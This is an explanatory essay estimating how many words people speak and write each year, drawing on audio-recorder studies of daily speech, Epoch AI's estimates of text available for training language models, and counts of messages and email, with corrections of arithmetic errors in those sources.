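# How many words humanity speaks and writes in a year: the estimates and what they rest on

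## How many words a person speaks in a day

The few figures for how many words people speak and write in a year are all estimates, each made by multiplying a few measured quantities by several assumed ones. Psychologists and linguists had their own reasons for making them, including an old argument about whether women talk more than men. Much of the recent interest comes from people who build or study language models and want to know how much language humans produce, either as training material or for comparison with the models' output. Speech has been measured better than writing, though not necessarily well.

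The number of words humanity speaks in a year is the number of people alive, times the average number of words each speaks in a day, times 365. *Are women really (not) more talkative than men?* (Tidwell, Danvers and colleagues, 2025) found an average of 12,800 words a day among 2,197 people who wore audio recorders. At that rate, 8.3 billion people speak about 106 trillion words a day and 39 quadrillion a year (a quadrillion is a thousand trillion). The older and better-known average of 16,000, from *Are Women Really More Talkative Than Men?* (Mehl, Vazire and colleagues, 2007), gives about 133 trillion a day and 48 quadrillion a year. Each extra 1,000 words in the daily average adds about 3 quadrillion to the yearly total.

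Both totals are flows, meaning the number of words people produce in a period such as a day or a year. A stock is the number of words that have accumulated in stored form by a given date. For speech the two differ enormously, because almost none of the 39 quadrillion words are recorded.

Comparisons with language models also require converting words to tokens, the whole words or pieces of words that a model reads and writes. One token is about 0.75 to 0.8 of an English word, so 39 quadrillion English words would be roughly 49 to 52 quadrillion tokens.

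Most people don't speak English, though, and what counts as a word varies between languages. Chinese, Japanese and Thai don't put spaces between words, so anyone counting has to decide where each word ends. The full Chinese name of the People's Republic of China has seven characters, which a program can count as one word or three. Languages that use spaces also differ in how much a single word can express. The Turkish word *evlerimizde*, for example, means "in our houses". This problem arose on a small scale in the recorder studies. Students in one of Tidwell's samples, in Riverside, California, spoke Vietnamese, Spanish and other languages besides English, and the researchers translated every transcript into English before counting. For most of the world, then, "12,800 words" is best read as the amount of talk that would take 12,800 words in English.

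### How the recorder works

The older way to estimate daily speech was to lend people a tape recorder and let them switch it on themselves. The linguist Mark Liberman used recordings that 153 people had made this way for the British National Corpus to estimate that women spoke 8,805 words a day and men 6,073. Mehl and colleagues note that Liberman acknowledged that nobody knows how the participants decided when to record, so hours of talk may be missing.

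The Electronically Activated Recorder, or EAR, takes that decision away from the wearer. *The Electronically Activated Recorder (EAR)* (2001), by Matthias Mehl, James Pennebaker and three co-authors, describes the original version, a light tape recorder that switched itself on for 30 seconds every 12 minutes over two to four days. Later versions are digital and the schedule varies from study to study, but wearers still don't know when the device is recording.

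Transcribers set aside the files in which the wearer was asleep or had taken the recorder off. They type out the wearer's own words from the rest, and software counts them. Researchers then scale the count up to a full day. In an example from Tidwell and colleagues, someone whose 400 usable recordings contain 3,200 words spoke an average of 8 words per recording. At 30 seconds a recording, that is 960 words an hour, or 16,320 words over a day with 17 waking hours.

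The researchers assumed that adults are awake 17 hours a day, based on sleep guidelines that recommend at least 7 hours of sleep. For participants under 18, they assumed 16. They couldn't tell from the recordings when people woke up, because recording started and stopped at different times in different studies. If people were awake an hour less than assumed, the average would drop from 12,800 words a day to about 12,000.

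The average participant in the pooled data supplied 164 minutes of usable audio, from about 46 hours of wear. This makes any one person's figure unreliable, but such errors mostly cancel in an average over two thousand people. Errors from talk that the recorder systematically misses don't cancel. Ethical and legal limits keep the recorder out of many workplaces, so the scaling up in effect assumes that people talk at work about as much as they do elsewhere. A call-centre agent would talk more at work than this assumes, and a lorry driver less. *New Evaluation of the Electronically Activated Recorder (EAR)* (Manson and Robbins, 2017) also raises the concerns that the recorder may alter how people behave and that the people who agree to wear one may not be typical.

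### What the recordings show

Mehl and colleagues set out to test a popular claim by the neuropsychiatrist Louann Brizendine that a woman uses about 20,000 words a day and a man about 7,000. Their 396 participants, 210 women and 186 men, were all university students. They took part in six studies that began between 1998 and 2004, five in the United States and one in Mexico, and wore a recorder that was normally set to record for 30 seconds every 12.5 minutes. Women averaged 16,215 words a day and men 15,669, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Individuals varied far more. The standard deviation, a measure of how far people typically lie from the average, was 7,301 words for women and 8,633 for men, so a student who spoke 8,000 or 24,000 words a day was not unusual. The familiar figure of 16,000 comes from this work, and 87 percent of the data behind it came from Austin, Texas.

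Tidwell and colleagues left out the original data and pooled 22 other samples, with 631,030 recordings of people aged 10 to 94. The samples came from studies of other topics, such as divorce, breast cancer or meditation. Men averaged 11,950 words a day and women 13,349. After adjusting for differences between samples, the researchers estimated the gap at 1,073 words, with a 95 percent interval of 316 to 1,824. The gap was clear only at ages 25 to 64.

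| Age | Men, words a day | Women, words a day | People recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–17 | 8,635 | 9,198 | 193 |
| 18–24 | 11,712 | 12,465 | 787 |
| 25–64 | 15,641 | 17,710 | 690 |
| 65 and over | 9,709 | 9,201 | 508 |

*Do women talk more than men?* (Blue, 2025), a University of Arizona news release, gives higher figures for the 25-to-64 group, 21,845 words a day for women and 18,570 for men. These come from the statistical model, which has a separate term for the share of women in each sample. The quoted figures seem to set that term to zero, as if the study had no female participants. Using the actual share, 62 percent, lowers them to about 17,700 and 14,400, much closer to the plain averages in the table. The plain averages are safer for estimating a world total.

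The quietest participant spoke an estimated 62 words a day and the most talkative 124,134. The upper figure is equivalent to 122 words in every minute of a 17-hour day, which is close to nonstop talk and surely due in part to which half-minutes the recorder happened to catch. Such extremes have little effect on a total, since removing the two people above 120,000 words lowers the average by only about 100. The median participant spoke 11,013 words, well below the mean, but a population's total should be calculated from the mean because it reflects how much the most talkative people say.

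### The fall between 2005 and 2019

Mehl told Rajalakshmi (2026), in *Are we talking less?*, that his first reaction to the new average was to tell his colleague Valeria Pfeifer there had to be a mistake. Pfeifer rechecked the number and confirmed it. In 2026 the two published the decline as a finding in its own right in *Perspectives on Psychological Science*, reporting that people spoke about 338 fewer words a day with each successive year from 2005 to 2019.

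Tidwell and colleagues first reported the decline in an analysis they had not planned in advance. They added the year each sample's recordings began to their model for gender, which grouped participants by sample. Nobody followed the same people over those years, so the estimate compares different samples. The fitted line starts at 16,632 words a day in 2005 and drops by 338 each year, which leaves about 11,900 after fourteen years, a fall of 28 percent. The 95 percent interval for the yearly drop is 25 to 652 words, so the data are compatible with a trivial decline or with one nearly twice as steep as the estimate.

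Press coverage has confused these figures a little. *We're 'me-maxxing' so much, we're saying 30% fewer words a day* (Gioino, 2026) links the 28 percent to a drop from 15,959 words to 12,792, but that drop is 20 percent, the figure given in The New Yorker's *What Scientists Learned by Eavesdropping on Thousands of People*. The 12,792 is the average over all 22 samples, whatever their year, not the level in 2019.

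Much of the fall may well be due to a change in who wore the recorders. The model has terms for gender and year but none for age, and over-65s in these data speak little more than half as much as people aged 25 to 64. The four samples that began before 2010 had only 220 people in total, mostly students and middle-aged adults. Of the 671 people in samples that began in 2015 or later, 410 came from two studies of people over 65, in Austin and Tucson.

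The published sample descriptions allow a rough check that Tidwell and colleagues did not run. If we assign each sample the average for its age group, assuming that no group's talk changed over time, a straight line fitted by year still falls by roughly 300 to 400 words a year. This doesn't prove that talk held steady. Researchers recorded most of the older people late in the period, so a real decline would have lowered the over-65 average too, and we can't cleanly separate age from year with these data.

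The evidence for a fall is better among the young. When Pfeifer and Mehl split the participants at age 25, the daily count fell by about 450 words a year in the younger group and 314 in the older. The older group still mixes the middle-aged with the over-65s, so it still has the age problem, but the two studies of older people can't have affected the younger group. The 18-to-24-year-olds in the newer samples also averaged about 12,200 words, against 16,000 for the students whom Mehl and colleagues recorded around the turn of the century with the same kind of device and the same 17-hour assumption. That is 23 percent lower at similar ages, though on different campuses. People probably do speak less than they did, but the size of the fall for the whole population is much less certain than the figure of 28 percent makes it sound.

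In UMKC's *Are We Talking Less Than We Used To?*, an interview by her university, Pfeifer says the study cannot establish why people speak less, though she points to the spread of texting, email and social media over the same years. Mehl told Rajalakshmi that the number of words across all channels may not have fallen and may even have risen. In that case, text would make up for some of the lost speech in an estimate of everything people say and write.

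### From the samples to the world

The average would be accurate to about 380 words either way, or 3 percent, if the 2,197 participants were a random sample of humanity, but they were not. According to the sample list, 1,895 of them (86 percent) lived in the United States and the rest in Switzerland, Serbia and Australia. The Mexican students were in the 2007 study, not this one. Nobody was younger than 10, and the recordings stop in 2019. The table shows how much different assumptions would change the yearly total.

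| Assumption | Words per person per day | Quadrillion words a year |
|---|---|---|
| Average in Tidwell and colleagues | 12,800 | 39 |
| One waking hour fewer | 12,000 | 36 |
| World age mix, children under 10 silent | 11,800 | 36 |
| World age mix, children under 10 talk like adolescents | 13,200 | 40 |
| The 2005–2019 trend continues to 2026 | 9,500 | 29 |
| Everyone talks like Liberman's British volunteers | 7,400 | 23 |
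| People outside the West talk two-thirds as much | 9,100 | 28 |
| People outside the West talk half as much again | 18,300 | 55 |

Children affect the average less than one might expect. The adolescents averaged about 8,900 words a day, though they came from studies of two specific groups, children with asthma in Detroit and children recovering from injuries in Melbourne. Younger children have no comparable figure, since day-long recordings of toddlers usually count vocalisations instead of words. Roughly 16 percent of the world's people are under 10, 13 percent are 10 to 17, 11 percent are 18 to 24, half are 25 to 64 and a tenth are older. With those weights, the average is 11,800 if the under-tens say nothing and 13,200 if they talk as much as adolescents. The samples contain no small children, which raises their average, and too few people of the ages that talk most, which lowers it,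 so the two distortions offset each other.

If the downward trend continued in a straight line, people would speak 9,500 words a day in 2026 and none in 2054. The decline therefore has to slow at some point, but there are no recordings from during or after the pandemic to show whether it already has. Mehl guessed in the interview with Rajalakshmi that the pandemic had made the decline worse.

The evidence is thinnest for the other societies. The 51 Mexican students averaged about 14,800 words a day, only 7 percent below the average for all six samples in that study. Liberman's British figures are far lower, but gaps in the recording may account for much of the difference.

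For small-scale societies, the available measurements are of speech around children. *Children Learn Best From Their Peers* reports that in an hour a child could hear 16.3 minutes of speech among the Shipibo-Konibo of the Peruvian Amazon, 21.05 among Tseltal Maya in Mexico and 35.9 among speakers of Yélî Dnye in Papua New Guinea. The researchers urge caution in comparing these numbers, which depend on how many people are nearby as well as on how much each of them talks.

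Still, these figures give a sense of scale. Tidwell's participants spoke about 750 words per waking hour, which is five minutes of talk at an ordinary pace of 150 words a minute. A Shipibo-Konibo child heard 10.2 minutes of speech per hour from adults, about as much as two of those participants would produce. The child heard another 5.8 minutes from other children, so treating the young as silent would be a mistake.

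The highest of the three community figures is 2.2 times the lowest. If talk per person varied as widely between societies, each society would lie within a factor of about 1.5 of some middle value. The last two rows of the table apply that factor to the six people in seven who live outside Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand. The factor is a guess, and it changes the total more than age, sleep or small children do. Every row falls within the range of 5,000 to 20,000 words a day that the research group Epoch AI assumed in 2022. Recorder studies of adults in India, China or Nigeria would narrow that range more than any number of further samples from Texas and Arizona.

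## Epoch's 2022 estimate of all the text that could train a model

Epoch's range of 5,000 to 20,000 words a day comes from *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022), which tried to work out when language models would run out of text to train on. In October 2022 the largest training sets held about 2 trillion words, and their size had been doubling every 15.8 months. The amount of text in the world grows far more slowly, so if the trend continued, a training set would eventually have to contain all of it.

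The growth rate came from earlier work at Epoch, *Trends in Training Dataset Sizes* (Villalobos and Ho, 2022), which collected the training set sizes of more than 200 notable AI models. The date mattered because, according to Epoch, training on more text explained around half of the improvement in language models over the previous four years.

Epoch estimated limits for two categories of text. "High-quality" data meant books, news, scientific papers, Wikipedia and filtered web pages, which had all passed some kind of editor or filter. Epoch estimated that there were 4.6 to 17 trillion words of this and expected training sets to use it up before 2026. "Low-quality" data, a slightly misleading name, meant all text regardless of source, including the high-quality text as well as posts, private messages and transcribed speech. Nobody had counted this second category, so Epoch combined five rough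 models to estimate an upper bound.

### Five ways to size the stock

| Model | What it multiplies or adds | Trillion words a year | Stock, trillion words | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded speech | People × words spoken or written × share that passes through a device | 1,300–21,000 | 146,000 | 34,100–428,000 |
| Internet users | Users × 10,000–100,000 words a year | 50–500 | 2,010 | 647–6,280 |
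| Popular platforms | YouTube, Twitter and blogs, scaled up to the whole internet | 8.9–110 | 441 | 121–1,460 |
| Indexed websites | Pages in search engines × 500–50,000 words | none given | 221 | 52–6,530 |
| Common Crawl | New text in each monthly crawl | 8.3–44 | 96 | 45–284 |
| Aggregate | All five combined | | 741 | 69–71,300 |

The paper gives the first two flows only per person. The yearly totals here are those figures multiplied by 8 billion people and 5 billion internet users, respectively. A 90% interval is the range the authors gave a 90% chance of containing the true value.

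Common Crawl, a public archive that copies a large sample of the web every month or so, is the closest of the five to a measurement. Villalobos and colleagues start from the 5 to 10 terabytes of compressed text in each crawl, count half of it as new and allow for the compression. The indexed-websites model combines the tens of billions of pages that search engines list with a guess at their length. It gives no yearly figure for new text because the index had stayed about the same size for years. The appendix gives this model's range as 10 trillion to 1 quadrillion words, but the interval in the results table runs up to 6.5 quadrillion.

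The platforms model starts from three counts:

- YouTube users uploaded 500 hours of video a minute. If 5 to 50 percent of it contains speech, at 9,000 words an hour, that is 0.13 to 1.3 trillion words a year.
- Twitter users posted 500 million tweets a day, which the authors took to be 10 to 50 words long. They print a result of 2 to 20 trillion words a year, but 50 words a tweet gives only 9 trillion.
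- Bloggers published 7.5 million posts a day of 100 to 1,000 words, or 0.2 to 2 trillion words a year.

Some of these inputs are too high. GDELT Project's *A First Look At The Linguistic Geography* reports about 13.7 billion words in 2.5 million hours of transcribed television, roughly 5,500 words an hour, with speech in four-fifths of the airtime. Tweets also average fewer than ten words. These errors matter less than the next step, in which Epoch divides the total for the three sources by their share of all text on the internet. It assumes that share is between 5 and 40 percent, an eightfold range for which it cites nothing.

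The paper bases its internet-users model on examples. Someone who sends five ten-word text messages a day writes nearly 20,000 words a year, and a professional writer can finish a 100,000-word book in six months. The average user presumably falls somewhere around there. Multiplying the middle of the range, about 32,000 words, by 5.2 billion users gives 164 trillion words a year. That matches the paper's growth rate for this stock, 8.14 percent a year, so the model is at least internally consistent.

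The five stocks overlap, so adding them up would make no sense. Most pages in Common Crawl are also in the search engines' indexes, and tweets are among the things internet users write. The stocks are competing estimates, but they measure different things. One is text that somebody has already copied, another is text that people have typed somewhere, and the largest is words that passed through a device at some point. Much of the thousandfold width of the aggregate interval comes from this disagreement about what to count. Its upper end, 71 quadrillion words, lies far outside every model's interval except the speech model's.

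Epoch suggested reading the range according to who could gather the text. A single well-funded company such as Google very likely had access to about 100 trillion words. All the large technology companies together might have 1 quadrillion. Humanity might be able to gather 10 quadrillion through a worldwide effort lasting years, if it recorded every text message, phone call and video meeting, but Epoch considered such recording far beyond what the public would accept. The high end of the aggregate came from the two models Epoch trusted least.

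The two lower figures have held up fairly well. Educating Silicon's *How much LLM training data is there, in the limit?* (2024), a blog post that works through the sources one by one, estimates that there are 45 to 120 trillion words of good web text. It puts all stored text, most of it private messages and email, at around 2,000 trillion tokens, or 1.5 quadrillion words. These estimates are also rough, and some use the same kinds of inputs, so the agreement is only mildly reassuring.

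### The speech model and its misprint

The speech model's range of 5,000 to 20,000 words a day covers writing as well as speech. The paper equates this with half an hour to two hours of talk at 150 words a minute, citing Mehl and colleagues in support. It multiplies the range by the recorded share, the fraction of those words that pass through a digital device and could be stored. Phone conversations, text messages and video meetings count, whether or not anyone keeps them. The paper puts the recorded share at 0.5 to 50 percent and the result at 160,000 to 2.6 million words per person per year.

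These numbers are inconsistent. At the low end, 5,000 words × 365 days × 0.5 percent is about 9,000 words, not 160,000. Multiplying the two low ends exaggerates the spread, because both quantities are unlikely to be at their lowest at once. A fairer method treats each range as the 90% interval of a log-normal distribution, a bell curve on a scale where each step multiplies the value by the same factor. That gives 16,000 to 2 million words. The upper end is then about right, but the lower end is still only a tenth of 160,000.

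If the recorded share is 5 to 50 percent, the same method gives 150,000 to 2.2 million, close to the published range. So "0.5%" is probably a misprint for "5%", and the calculation probably used 5%. The paper has other slips like this. The caption of the table of low-quality stocks calls them high-quality, and the combined median for images lies outside its own interval. The released code would show which figure was used.

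It is also unclear how many years of speech the stock covers. The middle of the printed range is about 645,000 words per person-year, and 146 quadrillion divided by that is 226 billion person-years. Adding up the world's population for every year back to about 1987 gives that total. The recalculated range has a lower middle, so the count goes back to the early 1980s. Neil Papworth sent the first text message in December 1992, so the recorded share cannot have been close to its present level for that whole period.

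The growth rate in the paper suggests a later start. If the stock grows by 5.2 percent a year, the yearly addition is 7.6 quadrillion words, or about 950,000 per person, and the total would take a little over 20 years to build up. We can't tell from the printed figures which start date the paper uses. With either date, assuming a constant recorded share overstates the total. If the share had risen steadily from zero to its present level, the stock would be a little over half as large.

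A more basic problem with calling this a stock is that most of the 146 quadrillion words no longer exist anywhere, because almost nobody keeps recordings of ordinary phone calls. The figure is what the world would have if someone had saved everything. This helps explain why the paper's figure for what humanity could gather, 10 quadrillion words, is below the bottom of the speech model's interval. Gathering that many would mean recording from now on, which would take one to two years at the model's rate of 5 to 8 quadrillion words a year.

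### How much speech passes through a device

The recorded share is a larger source of error than the number of words people speak. The middle of Epoch's daily range is 10,000 words, and replacing it with the 12,800 that Tidwell and colleagues measured raises the result by 28 percent. The recorded share is uncertain by a factor of ten even with the misprint corrected.

British phone records give one fairly solid number. *Whisper's Wild Implications*, a post written during a paid work trial at Epoch, reports that UK users made 227 billion minutes of calls in a single year. At 150 words a minute, that is 34 trillion words, or about 1,400 a day for each of 67 million people. This is 11 percent of 12,800 words a day, perhaps somewhat less after subtracting silences and time on hold. Video calls and everything people type would add to the total. The geometric mean of a range from 5 to 50 percent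 is 16 percent, which seems reasonable for Britain, while 0.5 percent would be far too low. The share could be well below the British figure in countries where people make fewer calls.

The newer evidence is mostly about meetings. AI notetakers are programs that join a meeting, transcribe it and summarize it. KEYT's *AI notetakers have sat in on 1 in 3 US workers' meetings* reports a July 2026 survey of 500 employed Americans, in which 33.4 percent said a notetaker had been present in their work meetings. Another 22.4 percent couldn't say whether one had recorded them. The survey doesn't show how many meetings or hours this involved, so we can't use it to estimate the share of speech that notetakers record.

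A generous guess is that each of those workers spends an hour of every working day in a transcribed meeting of six people who talk equally. Each worker would then speak about 1,500 words per meeting. Together, those words would make up only a little under 3 percent of what all employed Americans say in a week.

Most of these words may already have been in Epoch's recorded share, because a video meeting passes through a device with or without a notetaker. So notetakers probably add less to that share than to the stock of stored words. The New York Times' *All Those A.I. Note Takers?* reports that the tools turn up in meetings that nobody would otherwise have recorded, and that some video-call apps let users turn on transcription by default. Mayer Brown's *AI Notetakers* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes the result as a change from passing conversation to permanent data.

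It is less certain whether the habit will keep spreading. Bussewitz (2026), in *AI notetakers promise easy meeting recaps, but some professionals question their use*, quotes Amy Dufrane, who runs the human-resources certification body HRCI and thinks companies shouldn't use the tools at all. A Financial Times columnist (2026) expects recording to spread anyway and AI companies to be among the main beneficiaries, since the transcripts could help train models.

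Voice messages and wearable recorders might matter more in the long run. Voice messages are stored by default, and wearable recorders can pick up face-to-face conversation, which phones and video calls miss. There seem to be no good figures for how much talk either captures. Most speech is still face to face, so a popular wearable could raise the recorded share much more than meeting transcripts could.

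### Why a thousandfold error moves the date by only 13 years

Training sets were growing exponentially, so when they would reach the limit depended on how many times they had to double. Growing a thousandfold takes only ten doublings, or about 13 years at 15.8 months each.

The table shows when training sets would reach various stocks if they started from 2 trillion words in October 2022 and kept to that pace. These are simple recalculations that hold each stock fixed.

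| Stock, words | What it corresponds to | Doublings needed | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 69 trillion | Low end of the aggregate | 5.1 | 2029.5 |
| 100 trillion | One large company | 5.6 | 2030.2 |
| 741 trillion | Median of the aggregate | 8.5 | 2034.0 |
| 1 quadrillion | All large companies | 9.0 | 2034.6 |
| 10 quadrillion | A worldwide recording effort | 12.3 | 2039.0 |
| 71 quadrillion | High end of the aggregate | 15.1 | 2042.7 |
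| 146 quadrillion | Median of the speech model | 16.2 | 2044.1 |

The paper's simulation, which also varied the growth rate, gave a median crossing date of 2032.4, with a 90% interval from 2028.4 to 2039.2. The printed inputs give a later date, 2034 with a fixed stock and late 2035 once the stock's growth of about 7 percent a year is included. Something else in the simulation must therefore bring the date forward.

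Epoch made a second projection because it doubted that training sets could keep growing at the historical rate. Developers also need enough computing power to train on all that text. Under the scaling laws of the time, which describe how to divide computing power between a larger model and more data, the best amount of data grew with the square root of the computing power. A hundred times as much computing power would require only ten times as much text. This projection gave a median of 2040.5, with an interval from 2034.6 to 2048.9.

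Most of the uncertainty about human speech hardly matters for a forecast of this kind. Doubling the number of words people speak in a day would delay exhaustion by 16 months at most. The gap between the lowest and highest assumptions compared for the world's yearly speech, 23 and 55 quadrillion words, is equivalent to a delay of 20 months. Even the misprint makes a difference of only about two years, since changing 0.5 percent to 5 percent raises the middle of the recorded share about threefold. All these effects are smaller still in the aggregate of the five models, because speech is only one of them. But the estimate of how much people say in a year is still wrong by whatever factor the inputs are wrong.

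The small effect on the date also depends on training sets growing quickly. If they doubled every three years, the same thousandfold range would cover 30 years instead of 13. At first they grew faster than the 2022 trend. By May 2024 Meta's Llama 3 had a training set of about 11 trillion words, according to Educating Silicon, compared with the 4.6 trillion expected from the trend.

The medians of 2032 and 2040 are best read as a forecast made in 2022. Epoch AI replaced them in 2024 in *Will we run out of data?*, a revision with the same main title. Epoch had never put much weight on them. *Will we run out of ML data?*, its November 2022 summary, called it unrealistic to assume that the trends would continue and that nobody would find ways to learn more from less data. It gave only about a 20 percent chance that a shortage of data would significantly slow the growth of training by 2040, which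 was the geometric mean of answers from a poll of some of Epoch's staff.

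## Counting messages, emails and posts

Most of what people type passes through a company's servers, so estimates of writing can start from a count of items instead of a sample of people. The calculation multiplies the number of messages, emails or posts in a day by the share that is original and by the average number of words in each. The share matters because the counts include copies. A newsletter written once and sent to a million subscribers adds a million emails to the count.

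In *Smarter Than You Think* (2013), the journalist Clive Thompson estimated that people composed at least 3.6 trillion words a day in email and on social media, a calculation he called extraordinarily crude. He started from 154 billion emails, more than 500 million tweets, 16 billion words on Facebook, and a few million blog posts and comments. Nearly all the words must therefore come from email, at about 23 words per message, so he cannot have deducted much for spam and copies. If only 4 percent of the emails were original, roughly the share used in a later estimate, and these averaged 50 words, the total would be 0.3 trillion words a day.

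### Epoch's 2024 revision

When Epoch revised its forecast in 2024, it based the main estimate on the indexed web (the pages that search engines list) instead of on how much people say and write. Villalobos and colleagues searched Google for 100 words whose frequency they knew from a large sample of web pages. For example, if a word appears on one page in a hundred and Google reports 2.5 billion results, the index has about 250 billion pages. Their median estimate was also 250 billion, with a 95 percent interval from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. A page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text and a token takes up about 4 bytes, so 250 billion pages hold a little over 400 trillion tokens. The paper's simulation, which varies all three inputs, gives 510 trillion.

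The revision also dropped the 2022 split into high-quality and low-quality data. Epoch had assumed that web pages made up only about half of the high-quality text. In 2023 other researchers found that carefully filtered web pages could train better models than curated collections did, which left little reason to treat edited text as a separate category. Villalobos and colleagues write that this finding raised their estimate of high-quality text fivefold. Evidence that models can train on the same text several times added another factor of two to five. With these adjustments, they put the usable stock at about 300 trillion tokens and expect training sets to reach that size between 2026 and 2032. They leave out private messages because of legal obstacles and because competing companies hold them.

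The paper now uses human production only to check its estimate that the indexed web holds 510 trillion tokens. It estimates that internet users uploaded between 180 and 500 trillion tokens in 2024. Scaling this flow by the number of internet users in each earlier year and adding up the years gives a stock of 3,100 trillion tokens, or a little over ten years of uploading at the 2024 rate. Since this stock includes text behind logins, the paper treats it as an upper bound on the indexed web, and the 510 trillion estimate is well below it.

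With 5.4 billion internet users and 0.8 words per token, the flow is about 70 to 200 words per user per day, roughly the length of a couple of short emails. Epoch's 2022 model of internet users had a wider range, from 27 to 274 words a day.

The paper includes no derivation for its range of 180 to 500 trillion. Two calculations from its appendix come close to the lower figure. The four platforms it examines produce 12.4 trillion tokens a year and receive 6.8 percent of web traffic, and dividing the first number by the second gives 181 trillion. Adding the platforms' tokens to the paper's figure for instant messages gives 177 trillion. Only the second calculation adds instant messages, so it is unclear whether the range is meant to include private messages.

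### Four platforms and their share of traffic

The appendix estimates how much text the four platforms hold, then divides each total by that platform's share of web traffic to get a figure for the whole web. Several of the yearly totals do not follow from the stated inputs.

| Platform | Stated inputs | Printed, trillion tokens a year | Recalculated | Share of traffic | Implied stock for the whole web, trillion tokens |
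|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 3 billion users; each month 1 post of 60 tokens and 5 comments of 26 | 10 | 6.8 | 3.6% | 3,000 |
| Instagram | 66,000 posts a minute, 8–16 tokens each | 0.8 | 0.3–0.6 | 1.5% | 580 |
| Twitter | 300 million users, 1.3 posts a day of 7 tokens | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.3% | 1,370 |
| Reddit | 60,000 posts a day of 48 tokens, 500,000 comments of 21 | 0.075 | 0.005 | 0.44% | 140 |

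The text gives Instagram 100 million posts a year, but "a year" is a misprint for "a day", since 66,000 posts a minute is about 95 million a day. The printed token total is far too large to have been calculated from the yearly number. The Facebook and Twitter totals are about one and a half times what their inputs give, which hardly matters in an estimate meant to be right only to within a factor of ten.

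Reddit is a bigger problem because its daily counts give 4.9 billion tokens a year, a fifteenth of the printed 75 billion. Either the counts or the total must be wrong. If the counts are right, the Reddit-based estimate for the whole web is only 8 trillion tokens, and the geometric mean of the four platforms' estimates falls from 760 trillion to about 370 trillion. Recalculating the other three as well lowers it to about 250 trillion.

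Even with the printed totals, the estimate ranges from 140 to 3,000 trillion tokens, depending on the starting platform. Dividing by traffic assumes that every site holds the same amount of text per visit, but traffic mostly reflects reading and watching. A search engine gets enormous traffic and publishes almost nothing its users write. A family's Facebook group may produce thousands of comments that only six people see. Averaging four such ratios is not much more reliable than using one, and adding a fifth platform could easily change the average by half.

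These errors don't affect Epoch's exhaustion date, which is based on the indexed web. Epoch calculates that adding all the closed platforms and messaging apps would delay that date by only about a year and a half. The errors matter more to anyone who uses the appendix to estimate how much people write.

### Messages and email

One such error is in the figure for instant messages. Villalobos and colleagues start from 100 billion messages a day on Meta's apps in 2020, with an average of 5.66 words each, which they convert to 4.5 tokens. A token is about 0.8 of a word, so 5.66 words should be 7.1 tokens. They seem to have multiplied by 0.8 instead of dividing. The correct total is 258 trillion tokens a year instead of 165 trillion, so anyone comparing the printed figure with the output of language models would understate human messaging by more than a third. In words, the total is 207 trillion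 a year, which needs no conversion.

One estimate for email starts from 300 billion messages a day and assumes that 10 percent are unique, with 50 words each. After some rounding, this gives 625 trillion tokens a year. That figure is then compared with the stock of text on sites that search engines can't reach, although the email figure covers only one year. If people keep five years of email, the stored total would be about 3,100 trillion tokens.

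The May 2024 tally by Educating Silicon makes different deductions. It adds 45 billion daily messages on the Chinese app WeChat, 8 billion on Apple's iMessage and 4 to 5 billion on Snapchat to Meta's 140 billion, for a total of about 200 billion. It leaves out 23 billion SMS messages on the grounds that most are automated or marketing. The author then halves the total, suspecting that companies count a group message once for each recipient. For email, he removes 85 percent as spam, then three-quarters of the rest to allow for multiple recipients.

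| | Villalobos and colleagues | Educating Silicon |
|---|---|---|
| Messages a day | 100 billion | 200 billion |
| Share counted as original | all | 50% |
| Words per message | 5.66 | 5.85 |
| **Words a day in messages** | **0.57 trillion** | **0.6 trillion** |
| Emails a day | 300 billion | 350 billion |
| Share counted as original | 10% | 3% |
| Words per email | 50 | 50 |
| **Words a day in email** | **1.5 trillion** | **0.5 trillion** |
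| Both together | 2.1 trillion | 1.1 trillion |
| As a share of 106 trillion spoken words | 2.0% | 1.1% |

The tally has an arithmetic error of its own, since 350 billion emails less 85 percent leaves 52.5 billion, not 45 billion. Correcting it raises the email total to about 0.66 trillion words. The two estimates for messages agree closely, but this is partly luck. One uses an older count for a single company and deducts nothing, while the other starts with twice as many messages and halves the number. Both also take message length from the same study.

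Public posts add very little. Epoch's inputs for Facebook amount to 15 billion words a day, close to the 16 billion that Thompson gave in 2013. Educating Silicon's figures come to about 2 billion a day for Twitter and 8 billion for Weibo, a similar Chinese service. Together that is about 25 billion words a day, roughly 2 percent of what people type in private. Some of the inputs are inconsistent. Epoch assumes the average Facebook user posts once a month and Educating Silicon assumes nearly once a day, yet their totals for all the text on Facebook are 100 and 140 trillion tokens. Estimates of tweet length also differ. *Measurement project*, a personal web page of such estimates, uses 20 to 25 words, while Educating Silicon uses six. But even 25 words a tweet would add less than 0.01 percent to what people say and write.

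### How writing compares with speech

Typed private text is thus about 1 to 2 percent of speech, or 135 to 250 words a day for each person on Earth. Phone calls alone carry a similar number of words. Educating Silicon estimates 1.9 trillion words a day, based on 13.5 billion calls with a minute of talk in each. Epoch assumed in 2022 that 5 to 50 percent of language passes through a device, and most of that must therefore be spoken.

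People now write far more than they used to, though still much less than they speak. Thompson reports that even when letter writing peaked in Britain, in the late nineteenth century, the average person received barely one letter every two weeks. At 300 words a letter, that is about 20 words a day.

In The Tyee's *Talking Less Scrolling More* (2026), Pfeifer again attributes some of the apparent decline in talking to digital conversation. People may well text where they used to talk, but they don't seem to replace the words one for one. The estimated fall of 338 spoken words a day with each successive year is more than the average person types in a day, and over fourteen years it adds up to more than 4,700 words a day. The people in those recordings were mostly American and probably type more than the world average, but they would have to type about 20 to 35 times that average to make up the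 difference. If speech really has fallen that far, Mehl's suggestion that the total across all channels may have risen looks doubtful.

### Sent, received and copied

Message counts are hard to interpret because companies rarely explain what they count. In 2020 NDTV reported that WhatsApp delivered roughly 100 billion messages a day. Meta's *Facebook Today and Tomorrow* (2023) describes the 140 billion messages a day across all its apps as "sent". A message to a group of 20 is sent once and delivered 19 times, so the two counts could differ greatly. Educating Silicon treats the 140 billion as deliveries because 40 messages sent per user per day seemed too many. If they were messages sent, its estimate of the words in messages would double to 1.2 trillion a day.

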